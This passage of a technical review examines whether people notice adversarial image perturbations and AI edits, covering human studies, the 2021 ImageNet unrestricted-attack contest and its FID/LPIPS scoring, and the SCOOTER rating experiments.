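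Nebioglu and colleagues also calculated FID and LPIPS for both kinds of edit. The table compares a collection of faces with a collection of indoor scenes. Each arrow shows the effect of restoring the surroundings.

| Collection | FID | LPIPS | Drop in people's accuracy on edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 46.7 → 38.6 | 0.190 → 0.089 | 15.5 percentage points |
| Indoor scenes (SUN-RGBD) | 10.6 → 7.0 | 0.171 → 0.057 | 0.6 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

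Both metrics improved proportionally more on the indoor scenes, where people's answers hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the decoder doing its most visible damage to facial detail. People can immediately notice a small distortion around an eye but may miss a similar one in a bookcase. Two collections are too few to establish a general pattern, but here a larger improvement in LPIPS and FID came with a smaller effect on viewers.

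Nebioglu and colleagues call the restored edits in such scenes effectively imperceptible, but the drop of 0.6 points doesn't support that. It means only that people did about equally well with both versions, and they may have noticed both fairly often.

*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) distinguishes looking at an edit from recognising it. Webcams recorded where 59 people looked while they judged whether photographs had AI edits. The edits replaced an object with something plausible or implausible, and covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the picture. In a photograph of a dog on a bed, for example, the small edit replaced the dog with a cat or a toaster. An automated check rejected edits with obvious rendering flaws, so that people would respond to the content rather than to poor image quality.

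Large edits received 59.5% of viewing time and small ones 15.5%, although small edits attracted more attention than expected from their area alone. Plausibility made no clear difference to where people looked, but an implausible replacement roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. People looked at the edited region in 81% of trials but judged only about half of the edited pictures correctly, so they missed many edits they had looked at. These gaze figures are approximate because webcam tracking is imprecise.

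Deng's result and Nightingale and colleagues' finding on plausibility seem to conflict because the two studies used the word differently. Recognising an impossible shadow takes some reasoning about light, whereas most people know at once that a toaster is an odd substitute for a dog.

Deng also tried to predict, for each of 163 edited pictures, how often people would look at the edit without recognising it. Predictions based on the edit's area and plausibility had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual rates. A neural network that simulated viewers' eye movements did slightly better, at 0.55, but this accounts for only about 30% of the variation between pictures, even though the network received the exact location of every edit.

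In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026), evaluators judged 38.5% of the manipulated images to be manipulated, and the same share of the genuine ones. These average rates give a d′ of 0, which means the evaluators did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

### Equal pixel norms, different effects on people

If a pixel budget guaranteed that people would see the same thing, all changes within it would be equally harmless. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* with 399 participants, who each saw one kind of image and chose the best of ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial images designed to fool only a model, and a third saw images changed by a similar amount but designed to mislead people as well.

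The study used three norms, L0, L2 and L-infinity, each with its own participants. L0 counts how many pixels have changed. For this norm, a member of the team manually edited handwritten digits to mislead people. For the other two, the researchers used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and steered the attack towards images with high or low SSIM. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

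| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Designed to fool the model | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The same norm can therefore allow both a change that hardly affects people and one that makes them misidentify the picture. However, the limits were large. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the common limit of 8, and an L2 distance of 6 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 28 steps in pictures of this size. Smaller limits would allow fewer misleading changes.

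Sharif and colleagues measured which label people chose, and they say that whether an image looks conspicuous is a separate question. For example, people misread almost all of the hand-edited digits, but their average confidence was 4.19 out of 5, close to the 4.47 for unaltered digits. Changing a few pixels had apparently produced a different but ordinary-looking digit, so someone without the original would have little reason to suspect an edit.

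### Changes that affect a choice

Adversarial noise can also influence people's choices when it leaves the object recognisable. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The noise changed pixel values by up to 32 steps and made ten neural networks choose the wrong label of the two.

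Any noise might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also added the same noise upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture, and it had almost no effect on the networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) reports that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the noise the right way up than upside down (95% confidence interval). The average difference was 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

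In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, the options might be "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane with noise designed to make networks answer "dog". More than half the time, people chose the label that the noise was designed to produce, so the noise did more than hide the object.

Participants in these experiments may have noticed the noise, since Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made it strong enough to see on the screen. A participant could have seen speckle without realising that it favoured a particular answer. The effect shrank with longer viewing. When 50 other people judged cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial noise and 8.9% with the upside-down version. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from noise covering important details.

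They therefore ran new experiments with changes of only 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture. The noise in one version pushed networks towards a label such as "cat", and the noise in the other towards a different label, such as "truck", though the picture itself showed neither. People had to choose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Their choices depended on the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted version.

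Averaged over all noise levels, people chose the version that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance (95% confidence interval). With changes of at most 2 steps, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is a real but tiny effect (Cohen's d = 0.18). A network not used to create the noise chose it 85.3% of the time.

Agreement between people and networks also depends on the experiment's design. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

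Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which version looked more like a cat, not whether the two versions differed, so their 52% doesn't measure how often people noticed a change. Laidlaw and colleagues asked about differences, and people reported one in 7% of pairs with noise of up to 2 steps and 4.1% of identical pairs, which gives a d′ of about 0.26. The two studies used different images, noise and viewing times, so neither shows whether the people whose choices changed had seen the noise.

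### Inputs for a metric that predicts noticing

To predict whether people will notice an alteration, a metric would need information about the picture, the viewing conditions and the viewer's expectations, and LPIPS and FID lack most of that information.

| Input | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| The individual altered image | Yes | Only as part of a set |
| Whether the viewer can see the original | No; it uses the original in either case | No; it doesn't pair images with their originals |
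| Where the edit is, and whether people look there | No; it averages over positions | No |
| Whether the edited content makes sense | Only as far as its features reflect this | Only as far as its features reflect this |
| Viewing time, screen and distance | No | No |
| Warnings, how common alterations are, and the cost of a false alarm | No | No |

The inputs in the last row mainly affect the viewer's threshold, which can't be calculated from the images alone. It would be more realistic to predict d′ under fixed conditions. If viewers have the original, the metric should compare the altered picture with it. Otherwise, the metric should compare the altered picture with what people expect such a scene to look like, and give more weight to errors in faces, text and other places where people look closely.

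LPIPS could still be useful if researchers calibrated it by measuring d′ at several LPIPS values for one type of attack, with a fixed viewing time and a stated share of altered pictures. They would need to repeat the measurement for other kinds of edits or pictures, because the same fall in LPIPS can matter much more for a face than for a room.

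## The 2021 ImageNet contest: a score built from FID and LPIPS, then human referees

In early 2021, teams competed to alter ImageNet photographs so that classifiers would mislabel them. A formula combining success rate, FID and LPIPS scored the first two stages, and human referees decided the final ranking, so the same teams have both kinds of score. The contest was for unrestricted attacks, but people still had to be able to recognise the original object.

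### Three stages

Chen, Mao and colleagues organised the contest and describe it in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021). From each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they chose 15 photographs that the victim models classified correctly. They divided the 15,000 photographs equally among three stages.

| Stage | Images | Victim models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5,000 | EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101, Inception-v4 | Formula |
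| II (seven days) | 5,000 new ones | EfficientNet-L2, ViT-Large, ResNeSt-269 | Same formula |
| Final | 5,000 that contestants never saw | Not named | Human referees |

Contestants had no access to the victim models, so they developed their attacks on other classifiers and hoped they would transfer. The victim models also padded and blurred each picture before classifying it, which tends to weaken fine noise.

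The contest, listed on Tianchi as *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, allowed each team five submissions a day, and the leaderboard was to update hourly. A team could therefore slowly optimise against FID and LPIPS, without calculating either, by changing its attack and keeping the changes that raised its score.

About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The final included the ten best teams from stage II and ten more that experts chose from those ranked just below. Finalists submitted their programs, which the organisers ran on the unseen photographs.

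### The machine score

Let A be the attack success rate, as a fraction, and let c be the LPIPS value after raising anything below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowering anything above 0.7 to 0.7. The score was

100 × A × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(c − 0.2)).

The first term measures whether the attack works. The organisers included FID to keep the images natural, an idea borrowed from tests of image generators, and used the unaltered photographs as the reference set. They included LPIPS mainly to stop teams from cheating by submitting other pictures from the internet that happened to fool the classifiers. LPIPS would detect this substitution even if FID did not.

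| FID | Factor | LPIPS | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 or less | 1 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.3 | 0.894 |
| 50 | 0.866 | 0.4 | 0.775 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.632 |
| 200 or more | 0 | 0.7 or more | 0 |

An attack that succeeds on 80% of images, with an FID of 20 and an LPIPS below 0.2, scores 80 × 0.949, or 75.9. A stronger version that raises FID to 50 scores higher if it succeeds on more than 87.6% of images. If it also raises LPIPS to 0.3, it needs a success rate of 98% to match the first version's score.

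An LPIPS under 0.2 did not lower the score, which allowed fairly large changes to an image. If the contest's version of LPIPS, which used the VGG network, gave values similar to those for RAID, noise with a budget of 8/255 would have carried no penalty, and noise with twice that budget would have lowered the score by about 4%. Noise that carried no penalty was not necessarily invisible, since people in Laidlaw and colleagues' test often noticed changes of 8/255.

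The published formula also doesn't specify whether the 0.2 floor applies to each image or to the average. If it applies to the average, a team could keep half of its images at 0.1 and the other half at 0.3 without penalty.

One team, Advers, tried many methods in stage I and settled on ordinary pixel noise because it had a higher machine score. Although the contest allowed unrestricted attacks, its scoring formula led the team to choose the kind that a pixel budget would also allow.

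### The referees

In the final, annotators saw each altered picture together with its original. Five people judged whether the meaning of the picture had changed, and the majority decided. Five people also graded its quality on a five-level scale, and the organisers averaged the grades. The final score was

Σ s × q/5, summed over the images that fooled the victim model,

where s is 1 if the meaning stayed the same and 0 if it changed, and q is the average grade. An image with a grade of 4 adds 0.8 to the total. An image that fails to fool the model adds nothing, and neither does one that has turned into a picture of something else, however good it looks. The maximum is 5,000.

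The listed grades are in the wrong order for this formula, in which a higher q raises the score. Level 1 is for an altered image that is basically consistent with its original, and level 5 is for one in which the object is barely identifiable, so the formula would favor the worst-looking images if the list were taken literally. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), the winning team's paper, treats a higher level as better, so the referees presumably used 5 for the best images.

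The grades also mix two criteria. The top grade measures how close the image is to the original, while most of the others measure how easily a person can identify the object. None measures whether someone who saw only the altered picture would suspect an edit.

### How the rankings changed

The table lists the top five teams in their final order. The "quality part" is the score divided by the success rate, which leaves the FID factor multiplied by the LPIPS factor. It is calculated here from the published results, and the organisers do not report it.

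| Team | Stage I success | Stage I score | Stage I quality part | Stage II success | Stage II score | Stage II quality part | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96% | 81.98 | 0.943 | 82.76% | 74.93 | 0.905 | 2210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08% | 42.40 | 0.920 | 76.04% | 57.32 | 0.754 | 2114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 84.69 | 0.913 | 76.6% | 63.31 | 0.827 | 1861 |
| Advers | 95.14% | 87.80 | 0.923 | 80.0% | 66.27 | 0.828 | 1816 |
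| fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 71.17 | 0.909 | 80.0% | 56.37 | 0.705 | 1805 |

In stage I, the quality part of the score, based on FID and LPIPS, was nearly the same for all five teams, so their order followed the success rate. Advers led with 87.80, and GoodAdv was last of the five with 42.40. In stage II, the success rates were much closer together, so the quality part mattered more. GoodAdv was fourth of the five, just ahead of fangzheng00.

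The referees then ranked GoodAdv second and Advers fourth. The stage I ranking matched the referees' order for four of the ten possible pairs of teams, and the stage II ranking matched it for seven. A random ranking would match five on average.

This is weak evidence against the formula. Every stage used different images, the victim models changed after stage I, and teams could adjust their attacks to suit human referees. The five teams were also selected largely on their stage II scores, so their results can't show how well the formula separates good entries from bad ones. We also can't tell from the quality part which metric was responsible. GoodAdv's 0.754 could mean an FID of 86 with an LPIPS below 0.2, or an FID of 20 with an LPIPS of 0.38.

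### Success and quality in the final

The final score also combines success rate with image quality, but the published figures are enough to separate the two for some teams. Dividing the final score by 1,000 times the success rate gives the average grade of the images that fooled the model, with an image graded 0 if its meaning changed. Chen, Mao and colleagues report this average for the winner and success rates for two other teams. The remaining values in the table are calculated from the formula.

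| Team | Pixel budget (steps out of 255) | Success in the final | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 4 to 64, chosen for each image | 78% (calculated) | 2.85 |
| fangzheng00 | 16 | 78.4% | 2.30 (calculated) |
| Advers | 32 | 95.5% | 1.90 (calculated) |

Advers fooled the victim model far more often than the winner did, but its noise lowered its score by more than the extra successes raised it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's method, which averages the gradients from several randomly transformed copies of the picture at each step. In the team's tests with a budget of 16/255, adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, raised average success on three unseen models from 69% to 82%. The team left momentum out of its contest entry because it makes the noise easier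 to see, but used twice the budget, 32/255.

In stage II, Advers scored much higher than fangzheng00 on the quality part of the score (0.828 against 0.705), but the referees later gave it a worse average grade. If both teams kept roughly the same attack for the final, FID and LPIPS ranked the quality of their images in the wrong order.

The organisers attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of most of its images, but its success rate must also have been high. The winning team gives 2.3 as the next-best average grade after its own, and with a grade no higher than that, GoodAdv needed a success rate of about 92% or more to reach 2,114 points. It probably beat fangzheng00 mainly by fooling the model more often.

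### The smallest sufficient budget

The winning team, AdvRandom, started from the observation that some photographs need much less noise than others. A fixed budget that is large enough for a difficult photograph puts unnecessary noise on an easy one. The attack therefore looks for the smallest budget that will work on each image:

1. Divide the available classifiers into a training group and a validation group, with eight in each.
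2. Run a pixel attack against the training group, with a budget of 4/255.
3. Test the result on the validation group. If its combined probability for the correct label is below 1%, stop.
4. Otherwise, continue with the next budget: 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64.

The validation group is necessary because an attack can fool the classifiers it was developed on with very little noise, but that noise often fails on other classifiers. Testing an image on classifiers that weren't used to develop the attack better indicates whether the image will fool an unknown one.

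Liu and colleagues compared this approach with fixed budgets on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a victim classifier from neither group. For their contest pixel attack, the success rate rose from 63.9% to 69.4%. The average of 1/budget rose from 0.115 to 0.136, which means the typical budget fell from about 8.7 steps to 7.4. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they chose the stopping threshold by checking results on the victim. The contest entry used a threshold of 1% throughout.

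The contest offers a rough check, because AdvRandom and fangzheng00 used the same three techniques to help their noise transfer: random transformations of the picture, smoothing of the gradient, and momentum. Their success rates in the final were almost the same, but AdvRandom's average grade was 2.85 and fangzheng00's was 2.30. The teams developed their attacks on different classifiers, so the choice of budget may not explain the whole difference in grades.

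Even 2.85 is slightly below the middle level, which the organisers describe as "so so". The winning images were better than the others, but the grades aren't evidence that people couldn't see the changes.

### No generative model in the top five

The winning entry did not use an encoder, decoder or other approximation of the natural-image manifold, and according to the organisers' descriptions, neither did the other four entries. DemiguiseWoo penalised LPIPS and squared pixel error during its search, but the quality part of its score was no better than average among the five.

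GoodAdv's attack used a Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. The attack multiplied the strength of each pattern by an adjustable number and searched for numbers that would fool a classifier. It changed the fine patterns faster, because people are less sensitive to them, and used the same numbers for all three colour channels to avoid obvious colour shifts.

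Two of GoodAdv's members also published a manifold attack. In *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021) separate an image's fine detail from its broad structure, encode only the detail, and shift its latent code by a limited amount, much as Stutz and colleagues did with whole images. Xiang and colleagues say the work is based on the contest and mention the second-place finish, but the organisers describe only the Fourier method, so the result can't count as a success for manifold constraints.

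Xiang and colleagues compared their attack with pixel attacks on classifiers they had full access to. Converted back from the contest's scale, their reported FID is about 1.2 for their attack on ResNet-152 and 1.8 for projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. In the contest's formula, that difference would be worth less than 0.2% of the score. DIM, a pixel attack designed to transfer, had an FID of about 53 with the same budget. For a contestant facing unknown models, the increase in FID from making noise transfer could therefore matter far more than the reduction from a manifold constraint.

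The human stage also gave such constraints little advantage. The referees saw the original beside each altered picture, so they could spot even a natural-looking edit, such as the repainted wall. Small pixel changes fare better in that comparison. LPIPS would also have penalised attacks that redraw the scene. Three teams later measured average LPIPS values for ACA between 0.34 and 0.73, which correspond to factors in the contest score from 0.85 down to zero, although their versions of LPIPS may differ from the contest's.

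None of the top five teams used a generative model, but this doesn't show that such models would have lost. The results don't include how many teams tried one, and the diffusion-based attacks described earlier came after the contest. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, later applied their budget search to colour and texture changes, using a pre-trained decoder. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, examined whether people notice the changes this variant makes.

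## Six attacks judged by 346 people: the SCOOTER study

In SCOOTER (Systemizing Confusion Over Observations To Evaluate Realness), Fazlija and colleagues showed people one picture at a time and asked them to rate how real it looked. The contest's referees, by contrast, saw each altered picture beside its original. The main experiments covered three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The 346 participants could tell the altered images of all six attacks from real photographs, and automatic scores were mostly poor predictors of their ratings.

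### The photographs and the attacks

The researchers started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They removed pictures with no ImageNet object. They also removed pictures with several, because a classifier that switches from one object to another may still be right. From the remaining 39,394, they chose up to five pictures per class, taking those the victim model classified correctly with the most confidence. They then dropped or cropped pictures with watermarks, filters, coloured frames or other signs of editing, because a participant could reasonably have called them modified. This left 2,966 photographs, about three per class.

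The victim model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, so faint noise would rarely fool it. Each attack tried to alter all 2,966 photographs:

- SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture and leaves its brightness alone.
- cAdv recolours some segments of the picture by giving misleading colour hints to a colourisation model.
- NCF recolours segments with colours taken from a library of real scenes.
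- DiffAttack and ACA search the latent codes of Stable Diffusion, as described earlier.
- AdvPP samples from the product of two distributions. One favours images that the victim model misclassifies. The other comes from a fine-tuned diffusion model and favours images with the same content as the original.

Participants saw only altered images that had fooled the victim model.

### Checks on the participants

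Participants came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Colour-blind viewers would miss many of the changes, so participants first had to read the digits in five pictures made of coloured dots, one of which contained no digit. They then read about common kinds of editing and had to pick the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these edits in an ordinary photo editor so that participants wouldn't learn the look of a particular attack.

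Each person then rated 106 pictures in random order: 50 unaltered photographs, 50 images from one attack and six attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who failed two or more checks. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real").

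Only 135 of the 223 people invited to the SemAdv and NCF experiments gave usable ratings. For the other four experiments, the published dropout counts add up to more than the number of people who dropped out, so the exact failure rates are unclear. Some people who failed the colour test never chose the answer "I don't see a digit", which suggests inattention more than colour blindness. The strictness of the checks seems to have mattered little, since adding seven people who got only four of the six pairs right moved cAdv's average rating from −1.67 to −1.65.

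### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An attack paper can't show that its attack is imperceptible just by finding no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of real and altered images. The fewer people rate the images, the more likely it is that a real difference will not be significant. Suppose a handful of people rate the real images 0.4 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.1. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of a full point.

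Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, here 0.2 points either way. Let Δ be the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered ones. The procedure, called two one-sided tests, starts from the assumption that the ratings are not equivalent and tries to reject both of these possibilities:

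- Δ < −0.2 (people rate altered images as clearly more real)
- Δ > 0.2 (people rate real images as clearly more real)

An attack passes only if both are rejected at the 5% level, which means that the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above would fail, but a large study with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 would pass because its difference, though statistically significant, is reliably small. Fazlija and colleagues estimated Δ with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some raters being more suspicious than others and for each rater seeing a different selection of pictures.

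SCOOTER based the margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varies by chance. For each colour attack, the study drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from the 61 to 74 who had taken part. The groups' average ratings of real photographs spread over a range of at most 0.37, so the study set the margin at 0.2 in either direction. Any two such groups share many members, so the simulation understates the variation between separate groups, perhaps by half. The margin also has no direct link to what viewers care about. If 5% of an attack's images were rated 3 points lower than real photographs and the rest were rated the same, the average would fall by only 0.15 and the attack could still pass.

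### The ratings

The gap in the last column is the real photographs' mean rating minus the altered images' mean rating.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
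| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even AdvPP, the attack closest to the equivalence margin of 0.2, had a gap more than five times that size. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but the p-value for rejecting Δ > 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack. The opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would therefore be significant at any usual level.

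The gaps are large compared with those for ordinary photo editing. Across all six experiments, the average gap was 2.14 points and the typical spread of ratings was about 1.24, which gives a rough d′ of 1.7. The people who judged Nightingale and colleagues' airbrushed and rearranged photographs had a d′ of 0.56 to 0.80. The comparison is loose because a five-point scale limits how extreme a rating can be, and the two studies used different pictures and instructions.

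People's ratings of real photographs also depended on which attack's images were mixed in with them. These ratings were lowest in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, where people also spent longer on each picture, about 8.3 seconds compared with roughly 6 in the others. People apparently start to doubt real photographs when the altered images are harder to spot. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a fairer way to compare attacks than the rating of altered images alone. ACA has a slightly smaller gap than the simple SemAdv attack, even though SemAdv's images were rated higher.

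### What each attack did to the pictures

Fazlija and colleagues describe a typical defect for each attack. SemAdv tended to give pictures a subtle greyish tint. cAdv left distinct patches of colour. NCF often spread strong colour over the whole image, and in one example it turned much of a picture of a green lizard an unnatural red.

DiffAttack mostly changed edges in the background. It often left unnaturally smooth textures or damaged written text, both of which are expected given how diffusion models work. AdvPP subtly sharpened edges and deformed background objects. ACA in effect produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, with an abstract-looking main object and little background detail.

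ACA's ratings show that closeness to the original and typicality can differ widely. Its images differed most from their originals, yet people found them harder to tell from real photographs than DiffAttack's, which kept the original composition. A viewer without the original can't tell that the scene has changed, but can notice an overly smooth surface or a sign that has become unreadable.

The three diffusion-based attacks had a smaller average gap (1.79) than the three colour attacks (2.43), but SemAdv, which uses no generative model, did better than DiffAttack on both rating and gap.

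### Attacks that succeed more often look worse

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the victim model does not correlate with how well its changes escape notice, but their results suggest a trade-off. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and mean rating is −0.83 (calculated here from the published results). NCF succeeded most often and looked worst, while AdvPP succeeded least often and looked best.

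Selection could explain part of this. AdvPP fooled the victim model on about 241 photographs and NCF on about 2,735. If AdvPP succeeded only where a small change was enough, its ratings come from the easiest photographs, while NCF's also include harder ones.

The researchers later ran a seventh study, with 50 more participants, on GA-DMI-FSA, the colour-and-texture attack from the team that won the 2021 contest. Like the contest entry, it develops each image on other classifiers and looks for the smallest change that works. Its images were rated −0.52 on average, the same as AdvPP's. Real photographs in that study averaged only 0.49, so the gap was 1.01, the smallest of the seven. The attack still failed the equivalence test, and the opposite test would give a p-value of about 0.00015.

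GA-DMI-FSA fooled the victim on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs, or 3.6%. It searches for the smallest change that will fool a classifier, and changes large enough to fool the classifiers it was developed on were seldom large enough to fool a robust one. Searching for small changes therefore gave it the narrowest gap in the project, but also the lowest success rate.

### Fifteen metrics, image by image

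LPIPS and other full-reference metrics score each altered image individually, so Fazlija and colleagues could check whether images with better scores also had better ratings from people. They tested 15 such metrics, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, by calculating the rank correlation between scores and ratings separately for each attack. This correlation is 1 if the scores and ratings rank the images in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

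TOPIQ, which did best on four attacks, uses a network's representation of what a picture shows to weight distortions by importance. PieAPP is a network trained on people's choices between distorted images. The second column, calculated for this report, gives the average number of human ratings used to score each image.

| Attack | Ratings per image | Best metric | Its correlation | TOPIQ | Worst metric's correlation |
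|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.071 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.169 | −0.057 | −0.087 |
| NCF | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.149 | 0.127 | 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.097 | 0.097 | −0.156 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.039 |

No metric worked across all the attacks. LPIPS was never the best, and its correlation with people's judgments was below 0.46 for SemAdv and below 0.27 for the other five. LPIPS tracked the averages in Laidlaw and colleagues' test, but on this evidence it is little help in predicting which of two images from the same attack a viewer would notice.

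The correlations must be weak partly because of the ratings. One person's rating is a noisy measure of how an image looks, and most of NCF's rated images had only one or two. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) set out an early plan for the study, which called for about 690 people per attack so that every image would get at least ten ratings. The final number of participants is enough for a reliable average per attack, but not for reliable scores per image, so the true correlations for NCF, DiffAttack and ACA may be higher than the table shows. Too few ratings can't explain the result for AdvPP, because its images had the most ratings and the best metric's correlation was still only 0.097.

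These metrics also rely on the originals, which the participants never saw. SemAdv changes every picture along the same two dimensions of colour, so a larger distance from the original usually means a stranger colour. For this attack, nearly all the metrics agreed moderately with people's judgments. When ACA redraws a scene, the distance mostly measures how different the new scene is, which is a poor guide to whether it looks real.

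### Do distributional metrics reverse the human order?

Fazlija and colleagues also scored each attack's whole set of images with the Fréchet distance (FD) and the kernel distance (KD), using DINOv2 features instead of Inception features. They call the resulting ranking of attacks "almost the direct opposite" of the human ranking, and find NCF's low FD especially alarming.

The reversal is exact for FD. The table lists the attacks from best to worst mean rating. The number of images is the success rate multiplied by 2,966.

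| Attack | Mean rating | Images | FD | FD × images | KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 241 | 1,865 | 449,000 | 0.049 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 422 | 1,329 | 561,000 | 0.041 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 1,270 | 793 | 1,007,000 | 0.235 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1,341 | 696 | 933,000 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 914 | 548 | 501,000 | 0.074 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 2,735 | 147 | 402,000 | 0.067 |

FD falls at every step as the ratings get worse, but the image sets also tend to get larger, and a larger set lowers FD by itself. The researchers used Stein and colleagues' software, in which plain FD has no correction for sample size and normally uses 50,000 images per set. None of the attacks produced enough images for the corrected version. AdvPP's 241 images are far too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for DINOv2's 1,024 features.

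The fifth column shows roughly how much this matters. If FD were entirely sampling error, FD multiplied by the number of images would be similar for every attack. For AdvPP and the three colour attacks, FD varies almost thirteenfold, but the product varies only by a factor of 1.4. Most of the difference in FD between AdvPP and NCF could therefore come from the size of the sets. ACA and DiffAttack have products about twice as high and by far the highest kernel distances, so their features probably differ more from those of real photographs. This check is only approximate for sets this small.

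AdvPP's DINOv2 distance of 1,865 also looks implausibly high. Its images are edited photographs, yet the worst of the eight bedroom generators that Stein and colleagues tested, which create images from scratch, scored 636.

These rank correlations, calculated here from the published figures, rest on only six attacks:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Low FD and high mean rating | −1.00 |
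| Low FD and a large set of images | 0.83 |
| Low KD and high mean rating | 0.43 |
| High average TOPIQ and high mean rating | 0.37 |

With six points, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the perfect reversal does, and it has another explanation. Attacks that change pictures heavily succeed more often, which leaves more images to score and so lowers FD, but the heavy changes also lower the ratings. FD could therefore rank the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people even if it had no bias towards bad images. Chong and Forsyth had already warned that sampling error makes an earlier study's correlations between FID and human judgements unreliable.

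The unbiased kernel distance of Bińkowski and colleagues agrees weakly with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.43 across the six attacks. It correctly ranks AdvPP and SemAdv above the other four, but it also ranks NCF and cAdv, which people rated worst, above ACA and DiffAttack. With only six points, a correlation of this size could easily be chance, so we can't conclude from these data that distributional metrics either invert or track human judgement.

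The explanation for FD is not certain, because the study may not have used the full set of real photographs as the reference. Fazlija and colleagues say that they used all real and altered images for another group of measures, including coverage, the share of real photographs that have an altered image nearby. They report 98.3% coverage for AdvPP, but their figure for density, which counts how often altered images fall close to real ones, implies that AdvPP's 241 images could have covered at most about 1,680 real photographs, or 57% of the full set. The reference set for those measures must therefore have been smaller. If FD used only the 241 matching originals as its reference, much of the sampling error would cancel. The images are public, so anyone could settle the matter by computing FD between the unaltered originals of AdvPP's successes and the full set of photographs. A score near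 1,865 would mean that the edits contributed little to AdvPP's FD.

The researchers' combined ranking, which adds up points from eight measures, also puts NCF first, but its rank correlation with people's judgments is only −0.55. One of the eight measures is density, which would be about 1 for identical distributions. DiffAttack received the most points on density for its score of 6.3, but a score that high means its images cluster in areas close to many real photographs instead of spreading out as real ones do.

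### Vision-language models as raters

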